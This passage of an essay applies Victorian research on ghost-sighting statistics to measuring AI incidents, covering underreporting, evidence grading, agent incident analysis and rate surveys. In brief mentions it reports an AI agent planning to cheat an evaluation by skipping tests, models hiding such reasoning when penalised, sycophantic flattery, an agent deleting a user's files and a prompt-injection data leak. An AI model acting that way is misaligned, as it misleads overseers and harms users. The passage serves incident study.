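Medicine, unlike AI so far, has direct measurements of how much voluntary reporting misses. Hospitals keep a record on every patient, whether or not anyone filed a report, so researchers can read a sample of the records, count the injuries that treatment caused, and check how many of them staff had reported.

In *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (2011), David Classen and colleagues compared three ways of finding adverse events among 795 patients at three American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched the patients' records for clues that something had gone wrong, such as an order for an antidote, and a doctor then judged whether treatment had harmed the patient. This method found 354 adverse events. Automated checks on billing data found 35. The hospitals' voluntary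 reporting systems had picked up four, about 1% of the 393 found in total.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, found a higher reporting rate, 14%. Doctors identified harms in the records of a national sample of older and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and investigators then asked the hospitals which of those harms staff had reported. For 61% of the harms, hospital managers said that staff would not have regarded the event as something to report. For the other 25%, staff normally reported such events but had not done so this time.

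That breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that, for most of the missing reports, nobody got as far as deciding whether to speak up. Encouraging staff to be more candid would do little to bring in reports of events they did not recognise as reportable.

Results for drug side effects are similar. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared voluntary reports with a fuller count. The median study found that 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, doctors missed or failed to report a median of 95% of all reactions but 80% of serious ones, so serious reactions were about four times as likely to be reported as reactions overall. In hospital studies, about 95% of serious reactions still went unreported.

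These numbers don't transfer directly to AI. Hospital staff have forms and official channels for reporting, while AI databases depend mostly on the press, and some AI failures are far more public than a wrong dose. Record review also misses harm that nobody wrote down, so the medical figures probably overstate the share of harm that voluntary reporting captures. But if trained professionals with official channels report between 1% and 20% of the harm around them, it would be optimistic to expect much more from people who submit incidents they read about in the news.

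### Estimating the missing incidents from two lists

An analyst can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists by comparing them, a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count fish and epidemiologists to count patients.

Say that one database has 60 incidents of a certain kind, another has 50, and 15 incidents appear in both. Of the 50 in the smaller database, the larger one has 15, or 30%. If those 50 are a fair sample of all such incidents, the larger database must hold about 30% of the total. Its 60 incidents then imply a total of 200:

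total ≈ (incidents in list A × incidents in list B) ÷ incidents in both = 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200.

The two databases have 95 different incidents between them, so about 105 are missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, chance affects this estimate a good deal. Even if every assumption holds, a standard 95% interval for the total number of incidents runs from roughly 130 to 260.

The crucial assumption is that appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. This is almost certainly false for AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources, mostly news.

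Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 200 of them. One database picks up 60 of those 200 (30%), and another independently picks up 50 (25%). By chance, the two will share 15 incidents (30% of 25% of 200). The formula then gives an estimate of 200, which is the correct number of incidents in the news but leaves out the 800 that the press didn't cover.

The estimate becomes less accurate still if both databases favour the same prominent news stories. The overlap might then be 30 instead of 15, and the estimate would fall to 100.

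The estimate can also be too high if an analyst fails to spot that two differently worded entries describe the same event, because this shrinks the overlap. Missing five of the 15 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 300. This is a real risk with the OECD's monitor, which often splits one incident across several entries. After careful matching, though, shared news coverage is likely to be the larger problem, so it would be safer to read the result as "probably at least 200".

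A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as insurance claims or hospital admissions. These would still miss some of the same incidents as the news, because serious injuries are more likely to appear in all of them.

### Bounds in place of a single estimate

The alternative is to accept that the missing incidents could be almost anything and work out what can still be concluded. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. It gives a range of possible answers, which widens as the fraction of unreported incidents grows. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using it with AI incident databases to test whether more automated systems do more harm, but they leave this to future work.

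A simpler question shows how it works. Suppose that 60% of the incidents in a database involve chatbots, and that half of all incidents never reach the database. If none of the missing incidents involve chatbots, the true share is 30%. If all of them do, it is 80%. The data alone can't narrow the range any further. In general, if *p* is the share among reported incidents and *u* is the fraction of incidents that go unreported, the true share lies between

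*p*(1 − *u*) and *p*(1 − *u*) + *u*.

The width of the range is *u*. If AI incidents went unreported as often as drug reactions in the median study, *u* would be 0.94 and the true share could be from about 4% to 98%.

A range that wide accurately reflects how little anyone can conclude from the database without further assumptions. An analyst who wants a narrower range has to state what they are assuming. For instance, if half of the incidents are missing, an analyst who assumes that chatbots are involved in between 20% and 80% of the missing ones can narrow the range to 40–70%. Critics can then challenge that assumption directly.

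The same arithmetic applies to Gurney's cases. If 95% of the visions reported to him had coincided with a crisis, but he had heard about only one vision in a hundred, the true proportion could have been anything from just under 1% to almost 100%. More letters of the same kind would barely have narrowed that range.

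## Checking a single report and what it can prove

Gurney had little control over which stories reached him, but he could investigate the ones that did. In their chapter on evidence, Gurney and colleagues treat errors of narration and memory as a greater danger than errors of observation. Gurney thought errors of memory especially insidious because few people realise how much their memories mislead them.

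### How honest witnesses go wrong

Errors of observation usually began with a real person or sound. Two men at St James's Palace were waiting for a friend to join them for breakfast. They were standing at different windows, and both thought they saw him walk past, but within an hour his servant came to say that he was dead in bed. In another case, an amateur ventriloquist in a Ramsgate gymnasium imitated a distant wail from the seashore for fun. The manager's wife, who had several sons abroad, took it for the voice of one of them dying and needed more than three weeks to recover. If one of her sons had died that day, Gurney might have received an impressive letter about it.

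Gurney thought that mistaken identity could explain few of his cases, since most of the visions did not involve a real figure that the witness could have mistaken for someone else. He also needed witnesses to be right only about what they seemed to see. He wrote that a person who is a poor authority on whether sea serpents exist may still be a good authority on having seen what looked like one.

Errors of narration come from wanting to tell a good story. Gurney and his colleagues often tried to trace sensational newspaper items, and hardly one in a hundred held up when checked. Gurney trusted first-hand witnesses more because they wanted people to believe them, whereas someone repeating a friend's story could always blame the friend.

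One family story shows how much retelling can distort a report. In the version Gurney heard from her granddaughter, a Derbyshire woman was resting in bed on a summer afternoon after giving birth when her brother Frank, a handsome man of twenty, looked in through the bed curtains and left without a word. Her maid could find no trace of him on the long, straight road outside. Soon afterwards they learned that someone had just stabbed him to death at an alehouse. Gurney obtained a parish certificate, which showed that Frank was 36 and was buried on 4 February. If the visit happened on a dark winter evening rather than a summer afternoon, he could easily have walked off unseen. Gurney concluded that the visitor might well have been Frank himself, slightly drunk, on his way to the alehouse.

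A witness can misremember without any wish to impress. Suppose a man hears someone call his name when nobody is near, and thinks little of it. A few days later he learns that a friend has died. As he tries to recall the sound, he begins to hear his friend's voice in it, and eventually he is certain that he recognised the voice at the time. Gurney described this process but said that his inquiries had not turned up one definite example. This offers limited reassurance, because comparing earlier and later accounts can reveal the error only if the witness gave an early account. Witnesses who recorded their experience before the news came had the least opportunity to make this mistake.

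Memory can understate a strange experience as well as exaggerate it. Gurney knew of several people who had strange experiences while clearly awake and later remembered them as dreams.

### Why memory tightens a coincidence

Gurney considered dates the weakest point in this kind of evidence. Someone who hears a phantom voice rarely writes down the date. When news of a death arrives, it seems to explain the voice, but only if the two happened at the same time. The witness therefore infers that they did, and soon remembers the inference as a fact.

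When one of the two dates shifts in memory, it is usually the date of the vision, because letters and notices record the date of a death. One witness placed both a dream in the Crimea and a sister's death in England on 11 January 1878. The letter announcing the death gave the day as Wednesday, which was the 9th. Other people claimed that the time in a ship's log in the Indian Ocean matched a clock on an English mantelpiece to the minute, forgetting that the two places keep different time.

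Gurney didn't think this ruined his collection. News usually arrived within two days or so, and a witness then had only to remember whether the vision had come the day before yesterday. When he checked, "the same hour" often became "the same day", but the gap seldom exceeded his 12-hour limit. This defence is reasonable for accounts that people wrote down, or at least discussed, when the news came, but poor for an account that first appears years later. Gurney himself mentioned an honest witness who, after ten years, dated a vision to the night of a death, although the death had happened at least three months before the vision. He didn't name the witness, but the details fit a case that had already embarrassed him.

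### The judge and the reporter

In 1884 Gurney and Myers published a story by Sir Edmund Hornby, formerly the chief British judge in Shanghai, in the magazine *The Nineteenth Century*. A newspaper reprint, *A Judges Ghost Story*, said the story was so strange that it needed a witness of high authority, and quoted Hornby describing himself as "wanting in imagination, and no believer in miracles".

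Psi Encyclopedia's *Hornby Apparition* gives Hornby's account. He said that one night in 1875, a reporter he knew walked into his bedroom and asked him to summarize his judgment for the morning paper. Hornby was furious but gave him a summary, partly to avoid waking his wife. The clock showed half past one. After the reporter left, Lady Hornby woke and Hornby told her what had happened. In the morning he learned that the reporter had died at about one o'clock, leaving a notebook in which he had begun to write up the judgment. Hornby added that an inquest had found the cause to be heart disease, and that his memory was still quite clear nine years later.

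In August 1884, Frederic Balfour, a newspaper editor in Shanghai, sent the *Spectator* a letter from there, *A Ghost Story*, that contradicted nearly every detail of Hornby's account that anyone could check. According to Balfour, the reporter died at eight or nine in the morning, there was no inquest, and the court had no judgment to deliver. The colleague in whom Hornby said he had confided that day was in Japan. Hornby also had no wife to wake, because he was a widower and did not remarry until the end of April.

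*The Nineteenth Century* showed Hornby a similar letter from Balfour before printing it. Hornby conceded that the vision must have come about three months after the death but insisted that he remembered the rest correctly. His concession removed the coincidence that was the reason for publishing the story, and it is hard to see how the news could still have reached him the next morning. The Society withdrew the case and apologised.

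Some writers have defended the story. James Hyslop, an American psychical researcher, wrote in 1909 that private facts had forced the withdrawal and that the case itself was sound. Psi Encyclopedia reports a later writer's guess that Hornby had been sharing a bed with his future wife before they married, and changed the date to protect her. That would explain the missing Lady Hornby, but not the hour of death, the inquest, the judgment or the colleague in Japan. If Balfour was right about even two of those, Hornby's memory was unreliable even if the guess is correct.

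Hornby's very detailed account was inaccurate, even though he was eminent and sincere and nobody accused him of lying. Gurney and Myers could have checked it before publishing by writing to Shanghai, since a death, an inquest and a marriage all leave records.

### Grading a case by what came before the news

*Phantasms of the Living* appeared two years later with a scheme for grading cases. The main question was whether the witness had described the experience, or acted on it, before learning what had happened to the distant person. Where independent evidence established the death or other crisis and its date, Gurney listed five grades:

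1. Before the news came, the witness wrote a dated record that still exists, told someone who confirms it, or did something unusual, such as setting out on a journey, that other evidence confirms.
2. The witness claims to have done one of these things, but the letter has disappeared or the other person has died.
3. The witness first described the experience when the news came, and someone confirms this.
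4. The witness claims to have described it when the news came, but nobody can confirm this.
5. The witness claims to have noticed the coincidence at the time, but described it to nobody until later.

Gurney thought the third grade should probably rank above the second. Cases generally ranked below all five grades if the witness was the only source for what had happened to the distant person, although good evidence that the witness had soon told others could raise them.

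The scheme tests the right thing, because a witness can't adjust a story to fit news that hasn't arrived. Its weakness is that the top grade gives a dated letter and a friend's later confirmation equal weight. Hornby said he had told his wife about the reporter before he heard of the death. If she had confirmed this from memory, his story could have entered the top grade once someone had established the date of the death. A postmarked letter would have shown that he told the story before the news reached him.

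In 1887 A. Taylor Innes, a Scottish lawyer, challenged Gurney to produce letters written before news of the crisis arrived. Gurney's book already contained a partial answer. He said that he always tried to inspect such documents, and that he didn't think witnesses were especially likely to invent one that had since disappeared. But he also noticed that people in second-hand stories "made a note" remarkably often, while his own first-hand witnesses seldom did. This suggests that people tend to add the note when they retell a story, which is a good reason to share Innes's suspicion of letters nobody can produce.

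The shortage of written records had innocent causes. Most people would have thought a passing hallucination no more worth recording than a headache, and few families keep every letter. But a report is still weaker without those records, even when they are missing for innocent reasons.

### Could the whole memory be false?

Gurney assumed that his witnesses had at least experienced something. The Harvard philosopher Josiah Royce questioned this assumption in *Hallucination of memory and 'telepathy'* (1888). He suggested that startling news can produce an instant false memory of a dream or other warning that foretold it. The feeling would resemble the sense of having lived through a scene before. Royce said the idea needed a good deal of examination, which he was too ill to do.

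Gurney replied that year under the same title, *Hallucination of memory and 'telepathy'*. He agreed that witnesses might read details back into an experience after hearing the news, but denied that the whole experience could be false in more than a few of the cases he relied on. His best reason, which is built into his grades, is that a false memory that began with the news can't explain a letter written before it.

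Spoken confirmation is harder to judge. The critic Parish later argued that two people could share the mistake. *Oppositions of Science* mocks this with an imaginary Mr Brown, who comes home to find that a dog has bitten his son and excitedly reminds his wife that he dreamed it the night before. She, equally excited, agrees that he told her. A shared mistake is a far-fetched explanation when both people remember the conversation separately and describe it within days. It is less so when a husband and wife have told the story together for ten years. Royce's idea therefore weakens Gurney's lower grades most, but it also somewhat weakens top-grade cases that rest only on a relative's memory.

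### Grading reports about AI

A similar scale for AI incidents would rank reports by how the record came into being:

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System log | The inputs, outputs, actions and times | The company often controls it and may release only part |
| Conversation link shared from the service | The wording of the exchange | It may omit hidden instructions, earlier chats and actions outside the chat |
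| Screenshot | The wording on the screen, if genuine | Anyone can crop or fake it |
| User's recollection | That something struck the user as wrong | Wording, order and dates drift |
| News retelling | What people told or showed the journalist | It may rest on any of the above |

One advantage of a log over a Victorian diary is that software writes it automatically, before anyone knows the exchange will matter. The log will still exist when an investigator asks for it only if the company keeps such records long enough.

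In the last row, a journalist who has read the full log may provide better evidence than the user's memory, but one who has only interviewed the user provides worse. This scale can conflict with the AI Incident Database's order of preference, which puts first-hand social media posts last. A post with a working link to the conversation is better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than a respectable newspaper's paraphrase, though the newspaper may still be better evidence of what happened to the user afterwards.

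Gurney's question about timing also applies to reports of AI incidents. Suppose a chatbot's cruel reply becomes national news in April. A user who complained to the company about a similar reply in March can't have borrowed the details from the coverage. Someone who first remembers such a reply in May may have borrowed them without realising it.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police would rank near the top, because Anthropic and the police each held evidence of it and have different interests.

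Readers can't assume every numbered entry in the AI Incident Database has this kind of support, because the database records public allegations without ruling on them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" where the evidence calls for them. They also warn that calling a system "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect or unlawful conduct.

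Their rules for dates allow for some of the uncertainty that troubled Gurney. Editors should use the date of the event if they can, then the date when harm first occurred, then a well-supported date for a legal filing or first report, and the publication date only as a last resort. This is sensible for a database, but an investigator needs to know which kind of date an entry contains. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 that made it excessively flattering. A conversation from 24 April and one from 26 April could therefore involve noticeably different models, even if an article about both appeared in May.

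### What an investigator of an AI agent needs

AI agents carry out tasks by acting on the world, for example by browsing websites or editing files. A chat transcript may not be enough to explain what an agent did. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and look for a chain of causes. They group the possible causes into system factors, such as training and built-in instructions; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request.

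To tell these apart, an investigator needs three kinds of record:

- **Activity logs.** These cover the user's requests and the agent's actions, and may include its browsing history and its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out while working.
- **System documentation and access.** This covers how the developer trained and instructed the agent, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
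- **Information about tools.** This covers what the agent could reach, and whether the tools worked. One agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable.

Several causes could explain why Claude deleted the professor's syllabus and lecture notes. Claude might have misread the request, or the request might have been ambiguous. A tool might have reported an error that never reached the model, or the software might have given Claude broader file permissions than an editing task required. The log would show the request and the command that deleted the files, and the tool records would show what permissions Claude had and whether anything had malfunctioned.

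Public databases rarely contain this material. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to submit sensitive records, such as chains of thought, to a voluntary database. Even complete access may not show what caused an incident. OpenAI had every record of its own GPT-4o update but found the source of the flattery far from obvious. It suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together caused the problem.

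### Why a model's confession is weak evidence

After an agent deletes something, users naturally ask it why. It may reply with a fluent apology that gives a motive, which makes a good headline. But a language model writes this answer the same way it writes its others, from the conversation so far and the patterns it learned in training, which include many human excuses. It normally has no stored record of a motive, and if the user asks in a new conversation, it may not have the original exchange either.

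A user who asks "You panicked, didn't you?" also suggests a motive to the model. Ezell and colleagues note that users may reward agreeable answers over correct ones, so that training on their feedback encourages flattery or manipulation. A model with that tendency may accept an accusation because the user made it. One way to check is to make separate copies of the conversation and put a different accusation in each. If the model admits to panicking in one copy and to deliberate sabotage in another, both confessions are weak evidence of its motive.

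This is close to the problem Royce raised, because the explanation appears only after the event it is meant to explain. The explanation can still be useful as a lead. If the explanation is that the model mistook a folder for a duplicate, an investigator can check the log to see whether the model ever compared the two folders.

Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence than reasoning written afterwards, for the same reason that Gurney preferred letters written before the news arrived. Ezell and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on an OpenAI agent that planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising models for such reasoning can lead them to hide it. A written plan to cheat is therefore fairly strong evidence against a model, but innocent-looking reasoning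 is much weaker evidence in its favour.

### What one good report proves

One well-documented report proves that an event can happen. If a reliable log shows an agent deleting a file that nobody asked it to delete, the claim that this agent never does so is false, however many other sessions are uneventful.

The report says almost nothing about how often the event happens. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

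1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Over 10 million uses, a system that fails once in a million uses has a more than 99.99% chance of failing at least once, and so does a system that fails once in a hundred. We should expect a genuine report in either case, so a single report can't show which system people are using.

If someone reports that an AI agent deleted files, the agent's log can show the deletion command itself. Gurney's best cases proved less, because even a perfect record of a vision that coincided with a death could not rule out chance. He therefore argued from many cases together.

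An investigator can also test the cause of an AI incident directly by trying to make it happen again, which Gurney could not do with a death. The investigator sets up the same version of the model with the same instructions, the same tools and copies of the files, then repeats the task many times. Suppose an agent has leaked a user's private data after reading a web page with hidden instructions. If, in a hypothetical test, it leaks data in 40 of 1,000 runs with the hidden text and in none of 1,000 runs without it, the text almost certainly contributed.

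A failure to reproduce the event is less informative. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. The conditions may also have been unusual. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that offers generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's order. A test at a quiet hour might find nothing wrong. The company may also have changed the model since the incident. A good log from the day of the incident would still outweigh the clean runs as evidence of whether the failure occurred.

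## Estimating how often the event happens at all

Repeating one task a thousand times measures how often a model fails at that task, but it doesn't measure how often people run into the failure in ordinary use, which depends on what they ask for and how often they ask. Estimating that rate requires counting the uneventful cases as well. Gurney knew this in the 1880s, and he and his successors ran two surveys to find out how often people who are wide awake see or hear someone who isn't there.

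### Gurney's first survey

Gurney gathered 5,705 answers, according to William James's review in *Psychological Literature* (1895). In an 1884 circular, he asked about experiences people had had "when in good health", which excluded fever and delirium. The Society for Psychical Research lists the circular in *States Of Consciousness, Personality, Belief Systems*, a catalogue of its old papers.

The survey went back twelve years. Peirce summarised its result as one visual hallucination a year for every 3,000 people. In a sample of 5,705, that comes to only about 23 hallucinations in twelve years, so chance alone could easily have made the rate wrong by a third.

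Forgetting was a bigger worry. Parish, in *Hallucinations and Illusions* (1897), quotes Gurney's assumption that a distinct hallucination "is likely to survive in the mind on its own account", or will at least come back when someone asks directly. If Gurney's respondents had forgotten half of their visions, the true rate would have been one a year for every 1,500 people. The error would have helped his argument, because a vision that coincides with a death is more remarkable if visions seem rare.

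### The Census of Hallucinations

The Society had already begun a much larger survey when, in 1889, the year after Gurney's death, an international congress of psychologists in Paris took responsibility for it and named a committee in each country to run it. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and the Society's first president, led the English committee, though James thought the finished report was mainly the work of Sidgwick's wife, Eleanor. *The Census of Hallucinations* (Heywood, 1959) describes a team of volunteers who worked on the survey for five years.

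James ran the American branch, and his appeal for helpers, *Census of Hallucinations* (1890), gives the question. Collectors asked people whether, at a time when they were fully awake, they had ever vividly seemed to see a person, animal or object, to feel one touch them, or to hear someone speak. The experience counted only if, as far as the person could discover, it "was not due to any external physical cause".

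James told prospective collectors that "No" was as important as "Yes" for the statistics, and the paperwork encouraged them to collect both answers. Each sheet had room for 25 names, and people who said "Yes" described their experience on a separate form. A collector who approached only people with good stories would have had to leave most of the lines empty or hand in a suspicious run of "Yes" answers.

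The congress hoped for 50,000 answers across all countries by 1892, and the English committee eventually collected 17,000. Psi Encyclopedia's *Ghosts and Apparitions in Psi Research (Overview)* gives 15,316 "No" and 1,684 "Yes", but James gives 2,272 "Yes". The most likely explanation is that the committee wrote to or interviewed the people who had said "Yes" and then moved 588 of them to "No", for instance because they had been dreaming. On either figure, the great majority had nothing to report, and Gurney's 702 cases had included no such answers.

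### Collectors who already knew the stories

Volunteers chose whom to ask, so one who had heard that a neighbour saw her brother on the night he died might well start with that neighbour, without meaning to cheat. Parish pointed out that collectors already knew of 25% of the visions of living people that coincided with some event, but only 8% of those that did not.

The raw returns allow a rough check on how much this mattered. They contained 350 visions of living people whom the witness recognised, 65 of which coincided with the person's death. Dropping every vision that a collector already knew about would remove about 16 of the 65 coincidences and about 23 of the other 285 visions. The share of coincidences would then fall only slightly, from 19% to 16%. This test is strict, because some collectors would have asked the same friends anyway, but it relies on collectors admitting what they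 knew.

The committee struck out three coincidences that collectors had clearly selected, and concluded that collectors could have deliberately added at most ten of the remaining 62.

Other countries' collections were weaker. Parish reports that Léon Marillier, who ran the French survey, could get no further details or confirmation for most of his coincidences and suspected that witnesses had reported them as closer than they were. James had 12 death-coincidences from America by then, only five with any corroboration. One couple in the Munich collection woke to a sound like a glass door shattering, found nothing broken, and connected the sound with the death of the wife's father three weeks later.

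### Correcting for forgotten visions

The English committee did not share Gurney's confidence in memory. If people remembered every vision, the last month should supply about a twelfth of the visions reported for the last year. James gives the actual numbers for visual hallucinations. The last two columns leave out doubtful cases, such as figures glimpsed in bad light, through an open door or far off outdoors.

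| Period before the survey | Visions reported | Yearly rate implied | Without doubtful cases | Yearly rate implied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last year | 87 | 87 | – | – |
| Last three months | 42 | 168 | 30 | 120 |
| Last month | 19 | 228 | 12 | 144 |
| Last half-month | 12 | 288 | 5 | 120 |

The first pair of columns suggests that people forget most visions within months. Without the doubtful cases, the rate is fairly steady over the last three months, so the committee trusted the count for that period. Assuming that visions had been equally frequent in earlier years, it calculated that people had reported only about one in four. It multiplied the 350 recognised visions by four to get 1,400, then lowered this to 1,300.

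The committee treated the death-coincidences in the opposite way. A surprising number of these dated from decades earlier. People may simply never forget such an experience, but the stories may also have become more impressive over time. The committee assumed the second explanation and cut the 62 coincidences to 40. It then removed eight in case collectors had selected more cases than they admitted, and two more as an extra precaution, leaving 30.

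Thirty in 1,300 is about one in 43, compared with more than one in six in the raw returns. The committee tested the lower proportion against chance. To its credit, it had made corrections that weakened its own case by a factor of about eight.

They also made the result depend on a few small numbers. The multiplier of four is based on 30 visions in three months. Counting error alone could put it anywhere from about 2.7 to 5.7, even if visions come at a steady rate throughout life. James admired the report, but he noticed this weakness and predicted that sceptics would reply that "cooked returns are cooked returns", even when the people adjusting the figures had worked against their own conclusion.

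### Parish's objections and Lang's reply

Parish thought that no multiplier could rescue the comparison. He sorted the visions by age:

| When the vision happened | Visions | Coincided with a death | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last five years | 84 | 5 | 6% |
| Five to ten years ago | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| More than ten years ago | 99 | 55 | 55% |

Visions can't have been nine times as likely to coincide with a death in the past as in more recent years. People had evidently remembered the striking ones and forgotten the rest. Parish concluded that it was hopeless to compare visions that coincided with a death with those that didn't.

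His table includes all 65 coincidences but only 233 of the 350 visions. If the other 117 all belonged in the oldest group, the share of coincidences there would be about 25%, roughly four times the recent share instead of nine times. That difference would still support his point about memory. The recent figures support his case less well, because five in 84 is about one in 17, a higher proportion than the one in 43 that the committee finally used.

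In *Appendix A*, the Scottish folklorist Andrew Lang concentrated on a mistake by Parish, who had accused the English investigators of assuming that people remember dull visions as well as striking ones. Lang showed that their report expressly denied this. He added that Parish contradicted himself on the same page by mentioning the multiplier of four, which the investigators would not have needed if they had made that assumption. Lang guessed that Parish, when revising his book, had left in a passage about one of Gurney's older papers. He was probably right, since the passage has a footnote to Gurney. Parish's complaint was fair against the first survey but not the second.

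Lang's only answer on selection by collectors was that the committee had already noticed the problem and made large allowances for it. It had, but those allowances were still guesses about what the collectors did. Lang also defended a calculation in which people forget three visions in four, yet he wrote elsewhere in the same reply that a full hallucination is "really very difficult to forget". Both could be true only if most of the forgotten visions were slight.

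Parish's better point was that the committee ignored figures seen in bad light when it worked out the multiplier, but accepted coincidences with similar origins. In one, light reflected in a mirror turned into the figure of a sick friend whom the witness had sat up with the night before. Lang agreed that this case should not have counted. Including doubtful visions in both calculations would raise the multiplier from four to more than six, so the proportion of coincidences would fall by about a third.

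They also disagreed about what to divide by. Parish wanted to count the coincidences as a share of all false perceptions, including dreams and mistaken identity, which would have made them look far less impressive. Lang replied that dreams are a different kind of experience and much easier to forget. James's more exact answer was that an investigator may divide by all hallucinations but must then change the standard of comparison to match. The standard for visions of people is how many people die on a given day. If all hallucinations were counted, it would be the ratio of dying people to everything else in the world that someone might hallucinate, and nobody has statistics for that.

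### A modern survey: chatbots and psychosis

In 2025, newspapers reported that some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and journalists began to call this "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Nobody could tell from the stories how common such cases were.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, surveyed his readers to estimate how common AI psychosis is, and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not reveal the subject when inviting them, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely to respond than anyone else. He received 4,156 responses. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 98.1% said no and 1.7% said yes.

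Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. The calculation is then

4,156 readers × 150 acquaintances = 623,400 people,

among whom the readers reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year, on the grounds that chatbots had been popular for only a year or so. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high.

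People may not be able to survey 150 acquaintances accurately from memory, so Alexander also asked how many of the same acquaintances were identical twins or were named Michael. The answers implied that 0.3% were twins and 1.2% were Michaels, compared with true rates of about 0.4% and 1.3%.

That is a good test of the denominator but a poor one of the numerator. If readers had been thinking of only 50 people, both figures would have come out at about a third of the true rate. But everyone agrees on who is called Michael, and people don't usually hide their names. A friend who privately believes that a chatbot has chosen him as a prophet may tell nobody, while another reader may count a cousin who is merely too fond of ChatGPT.

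These errors matter more when the event is rare. The readers' answers imply around 7,500 Michaels, so a few dozen mistakes would barely change that total. But if 1% of readers wrongly reported one case, perhaps by stretching "close" to include a friend of a friend, that would add about 42 cases, more than half of the 77.

Alexander also asked for descriptions, and 66 were clear enough to classify. Six did not seem to involve psychosis. In 19 the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 the person had some other major risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen people had picked up odd ideas but remained mostly normal. Only six had no known risk factor and now seemed fully psychotic. Counting only that last group, Alexander put the rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Friends may not know someone's psychiatric history, so some of the six probably had risk factors too.

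His readers are unusual people, and he could not tell whether their risk was above or below average. He offered the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate when nobody else had one, and it is reasonable to use it that way.

A more formal survey has since appeared, but it measures something milder. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and got usable self-reports from 952. A screening questionnaire put 28% at elevated risk of psychosis. Within that group, between 13.3% and 30.7% agreed with each statement describing a delusion-related experience with AI, such as having paranoid thoughts about it or using it to reinforce a grandiose belief.

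Even the least common of these experiences therefore affected at least 3.7% of the whole sample, about 300 times Alexander's rate. The two results don't conflict, because agreeing with a statement about odd thoughts is much less serious than having a breakdown that one's friends notice. Buck and Maheux surveyed whoever answered their listing, and they did so only once, so their results can't show whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. Their survey is better evidence than Alexander's about mild experiences, but it doesn't measure how often people become psychotic.

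### Counting from a company's own logs

A chatbot company can use conversations instead of relying on people's memories. OpenAI did this for its October 2025 figure, which was that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The denominator includes users who wrote about something else that week, just as the Census denominator included people who said "No".

OpenAI could not have had staff read the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, so software almost certainly did most of the sorting. By the published figure, OpenAI flagged 15 users in every 10,000. If its software wrongly flags 10 users in every 10,000, two thirds of the people it flags never expressed suicidal intent. It will also miss people who hint at suicide without being explicit. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events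 can change the numbers significantly.

A weekly figure is also easy to misread as a yearly one. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week for a year. If the same group is in danger throughout, 0.15% of users are affected over the year. If a different group is in danger each week, the total is 52 times that, or 7.8%. The published weekly figure is compatible with any yearly total in this range.

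Outsiders can't settle these questions, because OpenAI holds the conversations and can't simply hand them over. An independent check would need someone with access to take random samples of flagged and unflagged users and have clinicians judge them without knowing who had been flagged. The unflagged sample would have to be large. If the software missed one user in 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would more often than not contain none of the missed users.

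One company's log also does not cover other companies. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini. Services that let users talk to invented characters may well have a different rate, since they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user believes.

### Driverless cars, where the miles are on record

Michael Santoro, a management professor who has advised the project behind Mengesha and colleagues' work, calls driverless cars the one area of AI where this problem largely disappears (*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, 2026). Cars record how far they travel, and American regulators require companies to report crashes, so anyone with both numbers can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies or cities.

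Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A difference that large, over that many miles, is much stronger evidence than any number of newspaper stories about taxis behaving oddly.

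The comparison still needs a rate for human drivers, who don't log everything. They often settle a scraped bumper privately, whereas a driverless car records the scrape. Comparing injuries reduces this problem because people are more likely to report them. An analyst also has to match the places and conditions, because miles on quiet streets in good weather are safer than the average human mile.

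Even 270 million miles is not enough to estimate how often the rarest crashes happen. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles, they would have two or three over that distance on average. A driverless fleet with the same crash rate would still have none about 7% of the time.

### Three denominators for one hospital

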